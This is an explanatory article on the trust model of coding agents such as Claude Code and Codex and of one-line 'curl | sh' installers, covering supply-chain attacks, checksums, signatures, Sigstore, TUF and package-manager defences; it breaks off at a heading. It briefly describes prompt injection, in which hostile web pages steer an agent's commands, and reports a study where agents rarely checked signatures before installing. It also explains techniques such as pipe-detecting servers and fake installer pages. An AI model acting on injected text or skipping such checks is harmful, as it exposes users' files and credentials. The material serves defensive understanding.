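# Coding agents with write access to local files, and the trust model of one-line installers

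## How coding agents and one-line installers come to run commands on a computer

A coding agent is a language model that does programming tasks by reading and writing files and running commands in a loop, until it finishes or the user stops it. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. Both companies also host agents on their own servers, but many people run them on their personal computers, alongside everything else they keep there. A one-line installer, which is older and simpler, is a command that people copy from a software project's website and paste into a terminal, where it downloads a script and runs it immediately.

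Coding agents and one-line installers both run commands on the user's machine that the user did not write, normally with all of the user's permissions. How much harm these commands can do depends on how the operating system starts programs.

### The shell, the home directory and permissions

A shell is the program that reads commands and runs them. Linux and macOS use sh, bash or zsh, and Windows uses PowerShell. When a user types `ls` into a terminal, the shell finds the program of that name and starts it, and the program prints a list of files. A shell can also take commands from a file (a script) or from the output of another program.

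A user's own files live in the home directory, which shells abbreviate to `~`. For a user named alice on a Mac, `~/Documents` means `/Users/alice/Documents`. Programs also keep their settings in the home directory, and its `.ssh` folder commonly contains the user's keys for logging in to other machines. The home directory usually also has a startup file, such as `.zshrc`. The shell runs the commands in this file every time it opens, so anyone who can add a line to the file can have a command run in every new shell.

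Operating systems mostly grant access to files by user, not by program. Each running program, or process, has a numeric user ID, and the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks that ID against a file's permissions. A process that starts another one passes on copies of its own IDs, according to the Linux man-pages project's *credentials(7)* (2025). So if Alice's shell runs a script, and the script runs the `rm` command (which deletes files), all three have Alice's ID and can delete any folder that she can. This protects users of a shared computer from each other, but it does very little to protect a user from a program that she started herself.

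System files are better protected than Alice's own files because they belong to the superuser, also called root, and an ordinary user cannot change them. The usual way to change them is with `sudo`, which, as Debian's *SUDO(8)* explains, lets a permitted user run a command as the superuser, typically after entering a password. By default, `sudo` then skips the password check in that terminal for 15 minutes, so a script that Alice starts there during that time can call `sudo` without prompting her. Programs that a `sudo` command starts normally run as root too. `sudo` therefore adds the power to damage the operating system and other people's files. A script running as Alice can delete her own documents without it, so refusing to type the password does not protect them.

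Coding agents also start with the user's permissions. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex runs by default with a real user's permissions and "can do everything the user can do". Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that Claude can do anything the user can do from the command line. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that handles messages and web browsing as well as files. They point out that every component runs with the same privileges as the whole agent, so no internal barrier contains a fault in any one of them.

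The products then restrict what the agent can do. By default, Codex can read files almost anywhere but write only inside the folder where the user started it, and it has no internet access. The operating system enforces these limits through a sandbox. Current versions of Claude Code start terminal sessions in a mode where a second model reviews most actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. Users can turn such protections off. In full-access mode, whose name varies by product, the agent acts without approval prompts or a sandbox. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code does not start in this mode as root.

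### One task through the agent loop

A language model only produces text, so it needs a program around it, called the harness, to open a file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the program that executes the model's tool calls, which are structured requests to act, such as writing a file or running a command. Strictly speaking, "Claude Code" and "Codex" are names of harnesses. The harness runs on the user's computer, while the model usually runs on the provider's servers.

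Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows one request, "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", from start to finish. The file `auth.ts` contains part of a program, and a second file contains tests for that part.

1. The harness sends the user's sentence to the model, along with standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model answers with a tool call: run `npm test`, the command that starts the tests of a JavaScript project. The harness runs it and returns the output, which reports three failures.
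2. The model requests the contents of `auth.ts` and of the test file. The harness reads both and returns them.
3. The model requests a change to `auth.ts`, then another run of `npm test`. The harness makes the change and runs the tests, and all three pass.
4. The model replies with a sentence for the user and no tool call. That ends the loop.

In this small task, the user typed one sentence and the harness carried out about five actions. Zhong and colleagues note that a session can run to hundreds of rounds, and Anthropic's toolkit for building agents sets no limit on the number of rounds unless the developer adds one.

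The harness can pause before executing a tool call and show the user an approval prompt, which asks whether to run it. If the user refuses, the harness reports the refusal to the model as the result of that call, and the loop continues. The model then typically tries a different approach or tells the user that it could not proceed.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one such exchange, in which a user asks for a diagram in the project's README file. The model's reply includes a tool call containing the tool's name (`shell`), a command that prints the file (`cat README.md`), the folder to run it in, and an identifier. Codex runs the command, attaches the same identifier to the output, appends the call and its output to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model. It does this every round, so the input keeps growing.

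The agent normally sends whatever it reads with its tools to the provider. The text of a file goes into the same input as the user's request, labeled with its source, and the model has to work out which parts are instructions. Prompt injection is the placing of text in material that a model reads, such as a web page, a document or the output of a tool, so that the model follows it as an instruction.

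### Built-in file tools and the shell tool

A harness usually gives the model two ways to reach the user's files. Zhong and colleagues compared six major harnesses and found that all of them have built-in tools for reading and changing files, alongside a shell tool that runs any command.

The makers of the harness also wrote its built-in tools, so the harness can check each call to them, which names a path and an operation. Claude Code's file-editing tool, for example, takes a piece of existing text and a replacement. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, the existing text must match the file exactly, including spaces, and must occur only once unless the model has explicitly asked to replace every occurrence. If either check fails, the file stays unchanged. The user can also add rules, such as one that forbids reading anything in `~/.ssh`. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* stresses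 that the harness enforces these rules, not the model. A written instruction to the model affects only what it tries to do, not what the harness allows.

The shell tool passes a line of text to the shell. That line can start a compiler, a version-control program such as `git`, a package manager, `rm`, or a program the agent has just written. The harness can inspect the text, but the text may reveal little about what the command will do. For example, `npm test` runs whatever commands the project's own configuration lists under that name. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, which compiles a Rust program. If a package the project depends on is malicious, its build script can read the user's SSH key and change the shell's startup file, while the approval prompt shows only an ordinary build command. This would be a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software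 or a distribution channel they already trust.

A coding agent can reach the same files through its built-in file tools or through shell commands, and a control on one route does not automatically cover the other. Harness makers have tried to narrow this gap. In Claude Code, a rule against reading a file also covers common shell commands that the harness recognises, such as `cat` and `head`, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. Claude Code's sandbox confines shell commands and the programs they start, but Anthropic's *Sandboxing* states that the built-in file tools do not run inside it. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a help page from August 2026, warns readers about this.

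Removing the shell tool would close the wider route but severely limit the agent. The built-in tools cover a fixed list of operations, so without a shell the agent could not compile a program or run its tests, and would have no direct way to check whether its changes work. Some recent designs instead give the model little besides a shell.

Claude Code runs each shell command in a separate process, so environment variables set in one command don't carry over to the next. Changes to files, such as deleting a folder, persist across commands.

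### Reading a piped install command

A typical one-line installer looks like this:

`curl -fsSL https://example.com/install.sh | sh`

| Piece | What it does |
|---|---|
| `curl` | Starts a program that fetches data from an internet address and, unless told otherwise, prints it. |
| `-f` | Makes curl stop with an error if the server reports a failure. Without it, curl could pass on the text of a "page not found" message, and the shell would try to run that as commands. |
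| `-s` | Silences the progress display and error messages. |
| `-S` | Brings the error messages back, so that only the progress display stays hidden. |
| `-L` | Follows redirects, in which a server answers with a different address to try. |
| `https://example.com/install.sh` | Gives the address of the script. The ending `.sh` is a convention for shell scripts. |
| `\|` | The pipe: sends the output of the program on the left into the program on the right. |
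| `sh` | Starts a new shell, which reads its commands from the pipe. |

All four options deal with the download, and none of them examines the script. With `-L`, the script may come from a different address than the one shown. Anthropic gives the example of a shortened bit.ly link that redirects to GitHub, a site that hosts software projects.

The user's shell starts `curl` and `sh` together and pipes the output of `curl` into `sh`, so the script goes from the network into the new shell without being displayed or saved first. The new shell can start running the first commands while the rest of the script is still downloading. Pressing control-C interrupts both programs, because the user's shell puts them in one process group, but it does not undo anything the script has already done.

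The new `sh` runs under the user's ID, so it can read or delete anything in the home directory. Some install commands end in `| sudo sh`, which runs the whole script as root. `sudo curl ... | sh` would run only the download as root and the script with the user's ordinary permissions. A script can also call `sudo` partway through, so the user may be asked for a password without having seen the command that requires it. The PowerShell equivalent on Windows is `irm https://example.com/install.ps1 | iex`, where `irm` downloads the text and `iex` executes it.

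### Who wrote the commands

Both practices raise the same question: who wrote the commands, and what stands between them and the files?

Whoever controls an installer script writes its commands, usually before the user fetches it. The script is on a server, so a cautious user could save it to a file, read it and then run it, but the one-line form exists to skip those steps. Once the line is running, the only barriers are the user's own permissions and, for system files, the `sudo` password.

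An agent's model writes commands during the task, in response to what it has just read. The user supplies a goal in ordinary language, which may not make clear what commands the model will choose. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that a request as plain as "clean the folder" can mask `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking, or `git clean -xfd`, which deletes every file that the version-control program is not tracking. If the model has read a hostile web page during the task, the page's author may also have influenced its choice of command.

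A harness, however, sits between the model and the machine and can hold each command for a check before it runs, which a bare pipe into `sh` cannot do. The product and the user's settings determine how many commands it holds and who or what checks them. In full-access mode, very little limits the agent except the permissions of the person who started it.

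## What a one-line installer asks the user to trust

Claude Code has a one-line installer, which on macOS and Linux is `curl -fsSL https://claude.ai/install.sh | bash`. A user who runs it relies on a web page, a domain name, a certificate, a server, a script and a downloaded program, and continues to rely on Anthropic's servers for updates. At each of these points, someone other than the user could change the commands that run.

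### The page with the command

Users normally copy the command from Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic's staff can edit that page, and an intruder might be able to as well. A reader would notice a changed command only by comparing it with a copy from elsewhere. Attackers have found it easier to build their own pages.

In March 2026, Push Security's *InstallFix* reported near-perfect clones of the Claude Code installation page. The attackers bought Google ads for searches such as "Claude Code install", so their pages appeared above the real one. The only difference that mattered was the install command, which fetched malware from the attackers' server. On some clones, clicking anything else took visitors to Anthropic's real site, so they could continue without suspecting anything. The malware matched Amatera Stealer, which steals saved passwords, browser cookies and session tokens. Cohen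 (2026) reports for Pillar Research that the campaign also targeted people without a technical background who build software by instructing an AI.

To hide the address from careful users, the attackers encoded it in the macOS commands that Push Security lists. It appears as a long string of characters, which the shell decodes just before `curl` fetches the script. These commands also contain the option `-k`, which makes `curl` accept any certificate. Anthropic's own command shows its address in plain text, so an encoded address is a warning sign, but only to someone who knows what the real command looks like.

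The method spread quickly. About a month later, Expel's *InstallFix* described fake Claude Code pages as commonplace, with versions for Windows and macOS. *Warning for Mac users*, a notice from Azerbaijan's computer emergency response team, describes Google ads that led people searching for Claude Code to a different password stealer, MacSync.

Users of Homebrew, a program that installs other software on macOS, had met the same trick earlier. According to SecurityWeek's *Homebrew macOS Users Targeted With Information Stealer Malware*, the developer Ryan Chenkie found Google ads in January 2025 that displayed Homebrew's true address, `brew.sh`, but led to `brewe.sh`. Later that year, researchers at the security company Kandji, now Iru, found clones of the Homebrew site with a doctored copy button. In the code Iru published, the button notifies the attackers each time a visitor copies the command.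 According to a summary of the research by the antivirus maker NPAV, the copied command ran the real Homebrew installer along with the malware, so the victim got a working copy of Homebrew and had no obvious reason to look further. In March 2026, AppleInsider showed another fake Homebrew ad above the genuine search result.

One-line installers appeal to criminals partly for technical reasons. The macOS feature Gatekeeper checks downloaded software before it first runs, but CrowdStrike's *Falcon Platform Prevents COOKIE SPIDER's SHAMOS Delivery on macOS* notes that a malicious one-line command bypasses those checks and puts the program directly on the victim's machine.

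### The domain name and the certificate

The genuine command names claude.ai, so the user depends on whoever controls that domain. *Why `curl | bash` is a dangerous bad habit* (Ferdinand, 2026) lists an expired domain and hijacked DNS among the ways an installer can go wrong. DNS translates domain names into the numeric addresses of servers, so an intruder who took over Anthropic's DNS records could send every new user to another server without changing the command.

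The `https` in the address gives some protection. Before `curl` accepts the script, it checks the server's certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that the server belongs to claude.ai. If someone on the same Wi-Fi network tried to substitute another script, the check would fail and `curl` would stop with an error. The check may not stop an intruder who controls the domain's records, because certificate authorities typically issue a certificate to anyone who can prove control of the domain. The check also doesn't cover the content of the script. As Ferdinand puts it, HTTPS does not guarantee that the server is honest.

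Some install instructions bypass the protection HTTPS provides. Atomic Object's *The Security Spectrum of curl* calls plain `http` by far the most irresponsible form of the practice, since anyone between the vendor and the user can then change the script undetected. It also warns readers about `-k`, which turns off curl's certificate check.

On a company network, the user may also have to trust whoever runs the company's web proxy. Many companies use a proxy that decrypts employees' web traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again with the company's own certificate. `curl` initially rejects that certificate, and the fix in Anthropic's troubleshooting guide is to make the install download trust the company's certificate authority. This is reasonable and often the only option an employee has, but the proxy's operator could then alter the script without `curl` reporting an error.

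A familiar domain is also little reason to trust a command when many people can publish on it. Moonlock's *Dangerous macOS malware is spread via fake Homebrew ads* shows Homebrew's genuine command beside a fake one. The genuine command fetches its script from `raw.githubusercontent.com`, where GitHub serves files from any public project, so the user also has to check the project name later in the URL. *Trust as a privilege?*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, makes the same complaint that a GitHub address is neither a signature nor a review. Push Security describes attackers using Claude's publishing feature to create public pages on claude.ai that presented malicious terminal commands as Mac utilities. The pages drew over 15,000 views before they came down. Many of those viewers may have pasted nothing, but anyone who checked the domain in the address bar would have found it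 correct.

### The server and the Codecov case

The script is a file on a server, so anyone who can write to that server's storage can change what every new user runs. That could be an employee, the hosting company or someone with a stolen key. The domain and certificate stay correct, so `curl` gives no warning.

In 2021, an attacker altered a script distributed by Codecov, a company that measures how much of a program its tests cover. Customers' build servers (machines that compile and test software after each change) downloaded the script, called the Bash Uploader, from codecov.io and ran it. According to Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis* (2021), the attacker found a key to the company's cloud storage in a Docker image (a packaged copy of a program and the files it needs) that Codecov had published, and used the key to edit the script directly in storage.

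Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021) reproduces the edit, a single line that sent the addresses of the customer's code repositories and all the environment variables to a server outside Codecov. Build servers often keep passwords and access keys in environment variables. The line printed nothing, timed out after half a second and ignored any failure, so an affected build looked normal.

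CISA's *Codecov Releases New Detections for Supply Chain Compromise* (2021), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, dates the first alteration to January 31 and the discovery to April 1. Codecov counted 108 separate periods between those dates when the altered script was live, so a customer could have read a clean script and run an altered one later the same day.

One customer eventually discovered the tampering by comparing the downloaded script's checksum, a short value calculated from a file's contents, with the one on GitHub. The two did not match because the attacker had changed the script in Codecov's storage but not the checksum on GitHub. Other customers could have made the same comparison all along, but Codecov conceded that it had never properly documented how.

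The same risk applies to personal computers, but a person is less likely to download the script while it is compromised, because people usually run an installer once and a build server may download such a script many times a day. The attacker in this case wanted credentials, but a script that can read them can also delete the user's files.

### The script and the program it fetches

Nakagami (2026), in *Claude Code Setup*, reproduces Anthropic's install script as it stood in May 2026. It is about 160 lines long and does the following:

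1. It works out the operating system and the type of processor.
2. It fetches the number of the newest version from a second address, `downloads.claude.ai`.
3. It fetches a list of checksums for that version and picks out the one for this type of computer.
4. It downloads the Claude Code program, calculates its checksum and stops if the two differ.
5. It runs the program with the instruction `install`.
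6. It deletes the downloaded file.

The comparison in step 4 would catch a damaged download, but Nakagami points out that it would not stop an intruder who controls the server. The list and the program come from the same place, so the intruder could replace both.

The installer for the Rust programming language works similarly but checks less. The Rust Project's (2026) script downloads a program called `rustup-init` over HTTPS, runs it without comparing a checksum, and then deletes it. The Rust Project's *Other Rust Installation Methods* acknowledges that some people have security concerns about `curl | sh`, and it offers separate installers whose signatures users can check by hand.

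Both scripts are short enough for a programmer to read, but they mainly download and run a much larger program, which arrives as machine code that very few people can inspect. Anyone who can publish a release, or slip code into one, decides what that program does. According to Anthropic's troubleshooting guide, `claude install` also will not install a release that it cannot confirm as genuine. This check is part of the program just downloaded from Anthropic's server, so it protects later downloads better than the first.

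### Automatic updates

The program keeps changing after installation. According to Anthropic's setup guide, Claude Code checks for a new version when it starts and periodically while it runs, then downloads and installs any update in the background. The new version takes effect at the next start. A user who read every line of the install script in May could be running quite different code by June without typing another install command.

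Whoever can publish a release can therefore reach existing users as well as new ones. An attentive user could notice that the version number has changed, but not what the new version does. By default, Claude Code installs each release as soon as it appears. Users can instead choose a "stable" channel, which runs about a week behind and skips releases with major faults, or turn automatic updates off. Waiting gives other people time to run into a bad release first, but it also delays security fixes.

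Automatic updating does not depend on piping an install script into a shell. Claude Code installed through Homebrew does not update automatically unless the user opts in. Rust's installer falls between automatic and opt-in updating. *Announcing rustup 1.28.2* (Rust Project, 2025) notes that `rustup` also updates itself whenever the user runs its normal update command.

### Cut connections, missing copies and selective answers

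Most of the chain described so far also applies to an installer downloaded in a browser. Sending the script straight into a shell adds three problems.

The shell runs the script as it downloads, so a dropped connection can leave the script half run. The shell may also run an incomplete last line. For example, a script might use `rm -rf ~/.tool/old` to delete an old version of a tool. If the download stops right after `~/`, the shell receives `rm -rf ~/`, which deletes the user's home directory. A break at exactly that point is very unlikely, but interrupted downloads are common. Anthropic's troubleshooting guide covers two `curl` errors that mean Bash did not receive the complete script.

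Script authors can prevent this by putting all the commands inside a function:

```
install_tool() {
    # all the commands go here
}
install_tool
```

A shell reads a function to its closing brace before it accepts the definition, and defining a function does not run it. If the script calls the function only on its last line, the function's commands do not run until the shell reaches that line. If the download breaks off earlier, the shell reports an error or stops. Rust's script follows this pattern and also puts the call to its `main` function inside a multi-line `case` statement, which the shell reads to the end before running any of it.

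Anthropic's script, in the version that Nakagami reproduces, has no such wrapper around its main commands. An interruption could leave the installation half-finished, for example with the program downloaded but not installed. The danger is small because the script deletes only its own download. But a user cannot tell from the install command whether a script has a wrapper or what it deletes. In a thread on the Rust users' forum, *Why official Rust sites asks to pipe curl to bash?*, the person who raised the objection conceded that Rust's script is safe when cut short, but still called piping curl to bash a bad habit because other scripts are not safe.

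Piping a script into a shell also leaves no copy to examine afterwards, and downloading the script again may produce a different one. After the 2021 attack, Codecov told customers who kept a local copy of the uploader to search it for the attacker's line. Customers who had piped the script had no copy to search, and Codecov could only advise those who had used it in those two months to replace their credentials.

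Finally, a server can send different scripts to different people. `curl` identifies itself in each request, so a server can show a harmless script to a browser and send a different one to `curl`. Responses can also vary for innocent reasons. In a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude Code, the install address can return a web page, and Bash then fails on the first line of HTML.

A server can distinguish a download piped into a shell from one where `curl` only displays the script. When the shell reaches a slow command, it stops reading until the command finishes. If enough data follows, the pipe fills up, `curl` has to wait, and the server can detect the stalled transmission. Ferdinand demonstrated this with a harmless server. The longest delay was 0.01 seconds when he only displayed the script and 1.98 seconds when he piped it into Bash, which led the server to send a different ending.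 The server and client ran on the same computer, with almost no network delay to blur the signal, and Ferdinand calls the signal imperfect. Still, the technique undermines the common precaution of reading a script before running it. Nakagami suggests viewing Anthropic's script with `curl -fsSL https://claude.ai/install.sh | less`, but if the user then runs the install command, `curl` downloads the script again, and the second copy may differ from the one the user read.

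### Whether piping is worse than an ordinary download

Defenders of one-line installers argue that the user must already trust the vendor to run its program. Claude Code can run commands with all of the user's permissions, so a malicious vendor would have no need to hide anything in the install script. Defenders also say that the traditional alternative, building software from source, is no better in practice. It often involves running a configuration script with tens of thousands of lines of generated code, which almost nobody reads. Atomic Object takes a middle position, arguing that the pattern is not insecure in itself and that downloading source code as an archive raises the same worries about the connection.

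Critics reply that trusting a vendor is not the same as trusting everything between the vendor and the user. Ferdinand's list of what the user must trust includes the domain, the hosting, the developers' accounts, the release process, and the absence of any break-in when the user presses Enter. Comparing a piped installer with one the user downloads in a browser and opens shows how much of this trust is required because of the pipe.

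| Link | Risk with an ordinary download | What piping adds |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | A fake page can offer a fake file. | The command can hide its address, and on macOS the malware avoids Gatekeeper's checks. |
| Domain and certificate | The same. | Nothing, unless the command turns off certificate checks. |
| Server | An intruder can replace the file. | No copy remains, and the server can single out piped downloads. |
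| Connection | A cut leaves an incomplete file. | The shell may already have run part of the script. |
| Program and updates | The same. | Nothing. |

The defenders are right about a dishonest vendor, which already controls the program and its updates and so gains almost nothing from the flaws of the pipe. Most of Ferdinand's list also applies to ordinary downloads.

Their argument is weaker when the attacker is an outsider. People who landed on the fake Claude Code pages trusted Anthropic but ran a command that didn't come from Anthropic. Criminals also use fake files, such as the counterfeit GitHub installers for the agent OpenClaw that Push Security mentions. But genuine projects have accustomed users to installing software by pasting unexplained commands into a terminal, which makes a fake command more convincing. Piping also helps an intruder on a vendor's server, who can make discovery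 less likely by sending an altered script only to people who pipe it, or only some of the time. The victims then have no saved copy of the script as evidence.

Few people probably read the scripts, but this matters less than it seems. In the Codecov case, one customer exposed the attack for everyone by comparing a copy of the script against a checksum, which did not require understanding the script.

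Piping a script into a shell has real faults, but they are the smaller part of the risk. The fake pages changed which script the user fetched, and the Codecov attacker changed the script on the server. Neither attack depended on a dropped connection or a server that detects pipes.

The user can also avoid the extra faults easily by saving the script before running it. `curl -fsSLo install.sh https://claude.ai/install.sh` saves it to a file, and if the download succeeds, the user can read that file and run it with `bash install.sh`. The shell then runs the same copy that the user read, and the file remains afterwards. The user can also compare the file with a checksum from another source, if the vendor publishes one. Saving the script does not protect someone who took the address from a fake page, and it does not make the program that the script downloads any easier to inspect.

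## What checksums, signatures and package managers add

A user who saves an install script to a file can check it before running it. Each kind of check stops a different attacker, but none helps a user on a fake page, because its creator can also supply a matching checksum and key.

### Checksums

The usual checksum, SHA-256, is a 64-digit hexadecimal number. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different number, and nobody knows how to make a second file with the same checksum as an existing one. If the checksum of the downloaded file matches the one the vendor published, the user has the file that the vendor described.

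Comparing checksums does not stop an attacker who can change both the file and the published checksum. The checksum in Anthropic's install script has the same limitation. *A Review of Attacks Against Language-Based Package Managers* (2023) notes that package managers, which install software from a shared collection, typically fetch the checksum with the package's other details, so someone tampering with the connection can supply a false one. Vendors rarely publish checksums for install scripts, according to *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security* (Monperrus, 2026).

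After the 2021 attack on its uploader, Codecov gave customers a way to check the script against a second server. The commands in *Validating the Bash Script on CI* (Hu, 2021) download the script from codecov.io, read the version number inside it, and compare the file with that version's checksums on GitHub. An attacker would have to break into both places to pass off a new script, but an attacker who controlled only codecov.io could still hand out a genuine old version, because its checksum is on GitHub too.

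### Signatures and the source of the key

A vendor creates a digital signature for a file with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. The private key does not have to be on the download server. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) describes Linux packages that a developer signs with a key stored off the repository. The signature covers the package's install scripts and a checksum of its contents. The package manager can therefore download from any mirror, even a compromised one, and reject an altered package.

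Checking a signature depends on having the right public key. A Linux distribution ships its keys with the system. A vendor with only a website usually publishes its key there, so a new user who downloads both the key and the program from a compromised server is no better off than with a checksum. A user who saved the key before the compromise can still detect that the program was replaced.

The signature also has to cover everything that runs. In April 2026, attackers replaced download links on the website of CPUID, which makes the hardware-monitoring programs CPU-Z and HWMonitor. Kaspersky's *CPU-Z / HWMonitor watering hole infection* (2026) found that the downloads contained the genuine signed program and a malicious library, which the program loaded when it started. Anyone who checked only the program's signature would have found it valid.

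Sometimes malware has a valid signature. In May, Kaspersky (2026) reported that the official website of Daemon Tools, a program that emulates disc drives, had been distributing an altered installer for almost four weeks. The attackers had concealed the malware by signing it with the developer's valid certificate.

### Sigstore and public logs

The owner of a stolen signing key may not notice the theft, because the thief can sign files in private and send them only to chosen victims. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, makes secret signing harder by keeping a public log of signatures.

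1. The developer, or the server that builds the software, proves its identity to Sigstore, for example through GitHub.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new key. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
3. The developer signs the release and discards the key.
4. Sigstore records the signature in a log that anyone can read. The log's structure exposes any attempt to change or remove an entry.
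5. The user's software checks the signature, the signer's identity and the log entry.

An attacker can get this software to accept a malicious release only by recording it in a log that the real developer can see. The log does not block the release, so someone has to check the log for entries the developer didn't make.

Even a watchful developer might have found nothing strange in the entries from May 2026, when attackers compromised TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), a post from a project that sets standards for recording how software was built, describes how the attackers got their code onto TanStack's build server, copied the credential that a release job uses to identify itself to Sigstore, and published 84 malicious package files. The signatures were valid, and the build records named the correct project and release procedure. But both build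 runs had ended in failure, and new packages had still appeared. According to SLSA, monitoring for that combination would have exposed the attack within minutes.

### The Update Framework and expired metadata

A signature on a vulnerable version stays valid after the vendor releases a fix. An attacker who controls the server can therefore keep offering that version to people who think they are up to date. The Update Framework (TUF), a design for distributing software updates, addresses this by dividing the signing among four roles and putting an expiry date on everything they sign.

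| Role | What it signs | Where the key usually is |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role | Offline, often split among several people |
| Targets | The checksums and sizes of the software files | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version numbers of the targets lists | Often on a server |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is newest | On a server |

An attacker who takes over the server but has no keys can keep users on an old version only until the timestamp expires, often within a day or so. Stealing the keys on the server would extend that period, but the attacker would still need the targets key to sign a malicious file. A project can also require several people to sign changes to the root list, so one stolen key is not enough to replace the others.

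The updater needs a first copy of the root list, which normally comes with the updater. TUF therefore protects updates better than first installations.

### Pinned versions and waiting periods

Pinning means choosing one version in advance instead of accepting the newest. A version number alone is a weak pin, because a compromised server can deliver a different file under the same number. Adding a checksum ties the pin to the exact file. Many package managers write such pins into a lockfile, which lists every package that a project depends on. *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (2025) found that every package manager studied except Gradle, a build tool used mainly for Java, recorded checksums in its lockfile. The developers interviewed for the paper relied on the package manager to compare the checksums and did not check them themselves.

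Some install commands accept a version number, but this pins the program and not the script that fetches it.

Pinning blocks security fixes as well as malicious releases, so some package managers now wait a short time before installing new releases instead. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructed 41 malicious releases and found that a strict one-day wait would have blocked 36 of them. According to Stephane Robert's blog, pnpm, a package manager for JavaScript, has enforced a 24-hour wait by default since April 2026. Its rival npm has offered one since February but leaves it off by default. The wait only works if someone else discovers the malware within the day.

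pnpm can also refuse a release whose publication records are weaker than those of earlier releases. *A Difference Without a Distinction* gives little reason to rely on this. Only 17.5% of attacked packages had earlier records to compare with, and the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 releases that pnpm flagged past it by adding records of their own.

### A server taken over for six hours

Tom's Hardware's *HWMonitor and CPU-Z developer CPUID breached by unknown attackers* reports that, according to CPUID's developer, the attackers controlled part of its website for about six hours. Kaspersky observed the malicious links for about 19 hours and identified more than 150 victims. Such takeovers continue. Jakobi's *G.SKILL-Website gehackt* describes altered download links on a computer memory maker's support page.

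Suppose that an attacker controls a vendor's download server from noon to 6 p.m., and that 100 people an hour install the vendor's tool.

| Installation method | Who runs the attacker's code |
|---|---|
| Bare piped script | All 600 people who install during the six hours. |
| Checksum on the same server | The same 600, because the attacker replaces the checksum too. |
| Signature made offline | Nobody who already has the vendor's key and checks the signature. New users who take the key from the server can still be fooled. |
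| Version pinned with a checksum before noon | Nobody. The altered file does not match, and the installation stops. |

The signature and the pin protect people only if something outside the attacker's control checks them. If the install script checks its own download, as Anthropic's does, an attacker who can edit the script can delete the check. An attacker can also serve a genuine old version with a known vulnerability, because its offline signature is still valid, unless the user's software enforces expiry dates.

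Someone who creates a pin at 3 p.m. records the checksum of the attacker's file and runs that file. Their next fresh download after the vendor restores the server fails because the checksum no longer matches, but by then the malware has been on the machine for hours.

People who installed the tool before noon are safe under all four methods, unless it fetches unsigned updates from the same server.

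### Checks that nobody runs

In some fields, users rarely have a signature to check. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, cites an earlier count in which only two of 30 supercomputing and quantum-computing projects published signed releases.

Coding agents rarely look at such evidence even when it is available. Shan had three models install six research projects in 1,920 trials, after adding signatures, build records or similar evidence to most of the copies. The agents opened any of this evidence before installing in only nine trials, and they never ran a command to verify it. Some copies had signatures from the wrong signer, but no agent detected this. Requiring approval before each command made no measurable difference, but a script granted every request, so the experiment did not test what a human reviewer would do. In a smaller supplementary experiment,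 Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 opened none of the evidence in 122 trials.

The test was a little harsh, because the agents already had the source code, had no network connection, and were asked to install the project, not to check it. Many programmers would also have skipped the signature check. But people do give agents tasks in this form, and Shan reasonably concludes that the harness should handle verification.

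### Distribution repositories and language registries

Package managers do some of this checking automatically. On Debian, a volunteer maintainer prepares each package, and the distribution signs the index that lists the packages' checksums. Debian's `apt` checks the signature against keys already on the machine, so someone who breaks into a mirror cannot add a package undetected. But the packages' install scripts run as root without a sandbox, so the user's safety depends on whom the distribution allows to contribute.

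Language registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, let almost anyone publish without going through a maintainer. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that npm holds more than 3.57 million packages and that installing an average package means implicitly trusting 79 others. For years, `npm install` ran any install scripts in those packages with the user's full permissions, which amounted to a one-line installer for every dependency. Only 2.2% of npm packages declare install scripts, but 81.6% of the 6,420 malicious releases that Guo and colleagues collected did.

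GitHub, which owns npm, changed the default in July 2026. Its *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced npm 12, which runs a dependency's install script only if the project has approved it. *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that the block also covers packages without an explicit script that npm would otherwise compile automatically. By default, npm 12 also refuses dependencies that come straight from a Git repository or a web address. *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) had warned in February that a Git dependency could include a settings file that made npm run a different program in place of `git`, allowing the dependency to execute code even with install scripts turned off.

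Other package managers differ widely:

| Package manager | What a package can run | What the user can restrict |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm, Bun, Deno (JavaScript) | Install scripts | Off by default, with approval for each package. Bun approves some well-known packages in advance. |
| pip (Python) | Nothing from a prebuilt package; build code from a source package | An option refuses source packages, but it is not the default. |
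| conda (mainly Python and scientific software) | Scripts during installation and removal | No switch turns them off. |
| Cargo (Rust) | Build scripts during compilation | No switch turns off a dependency's script. |
| Go | Normally nothing, since Go only compiles the code | No switch needed. |

PyPI has also stopped accepting new files for older releases, according to *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* (Trent, 2026). Stephane Robert's blog gives the limit as 14 days. This closes a gap in pinning by version number, because someone who steals an author's account can no longer add a malicious file to an old version that many projects use.

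An allowlist for install scripts controls only what happens during installation. Malicious code elsewhere in the package can still run when the user starts a program that depends on it, or when an agent runs the tests. The npm allowlist is also easy to loosen. The npm manual describes a command that approves every pending script at once, and npm stores the approvals in the project's `package.json` file, which a coding agent can normally edit.

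### Reading the script first

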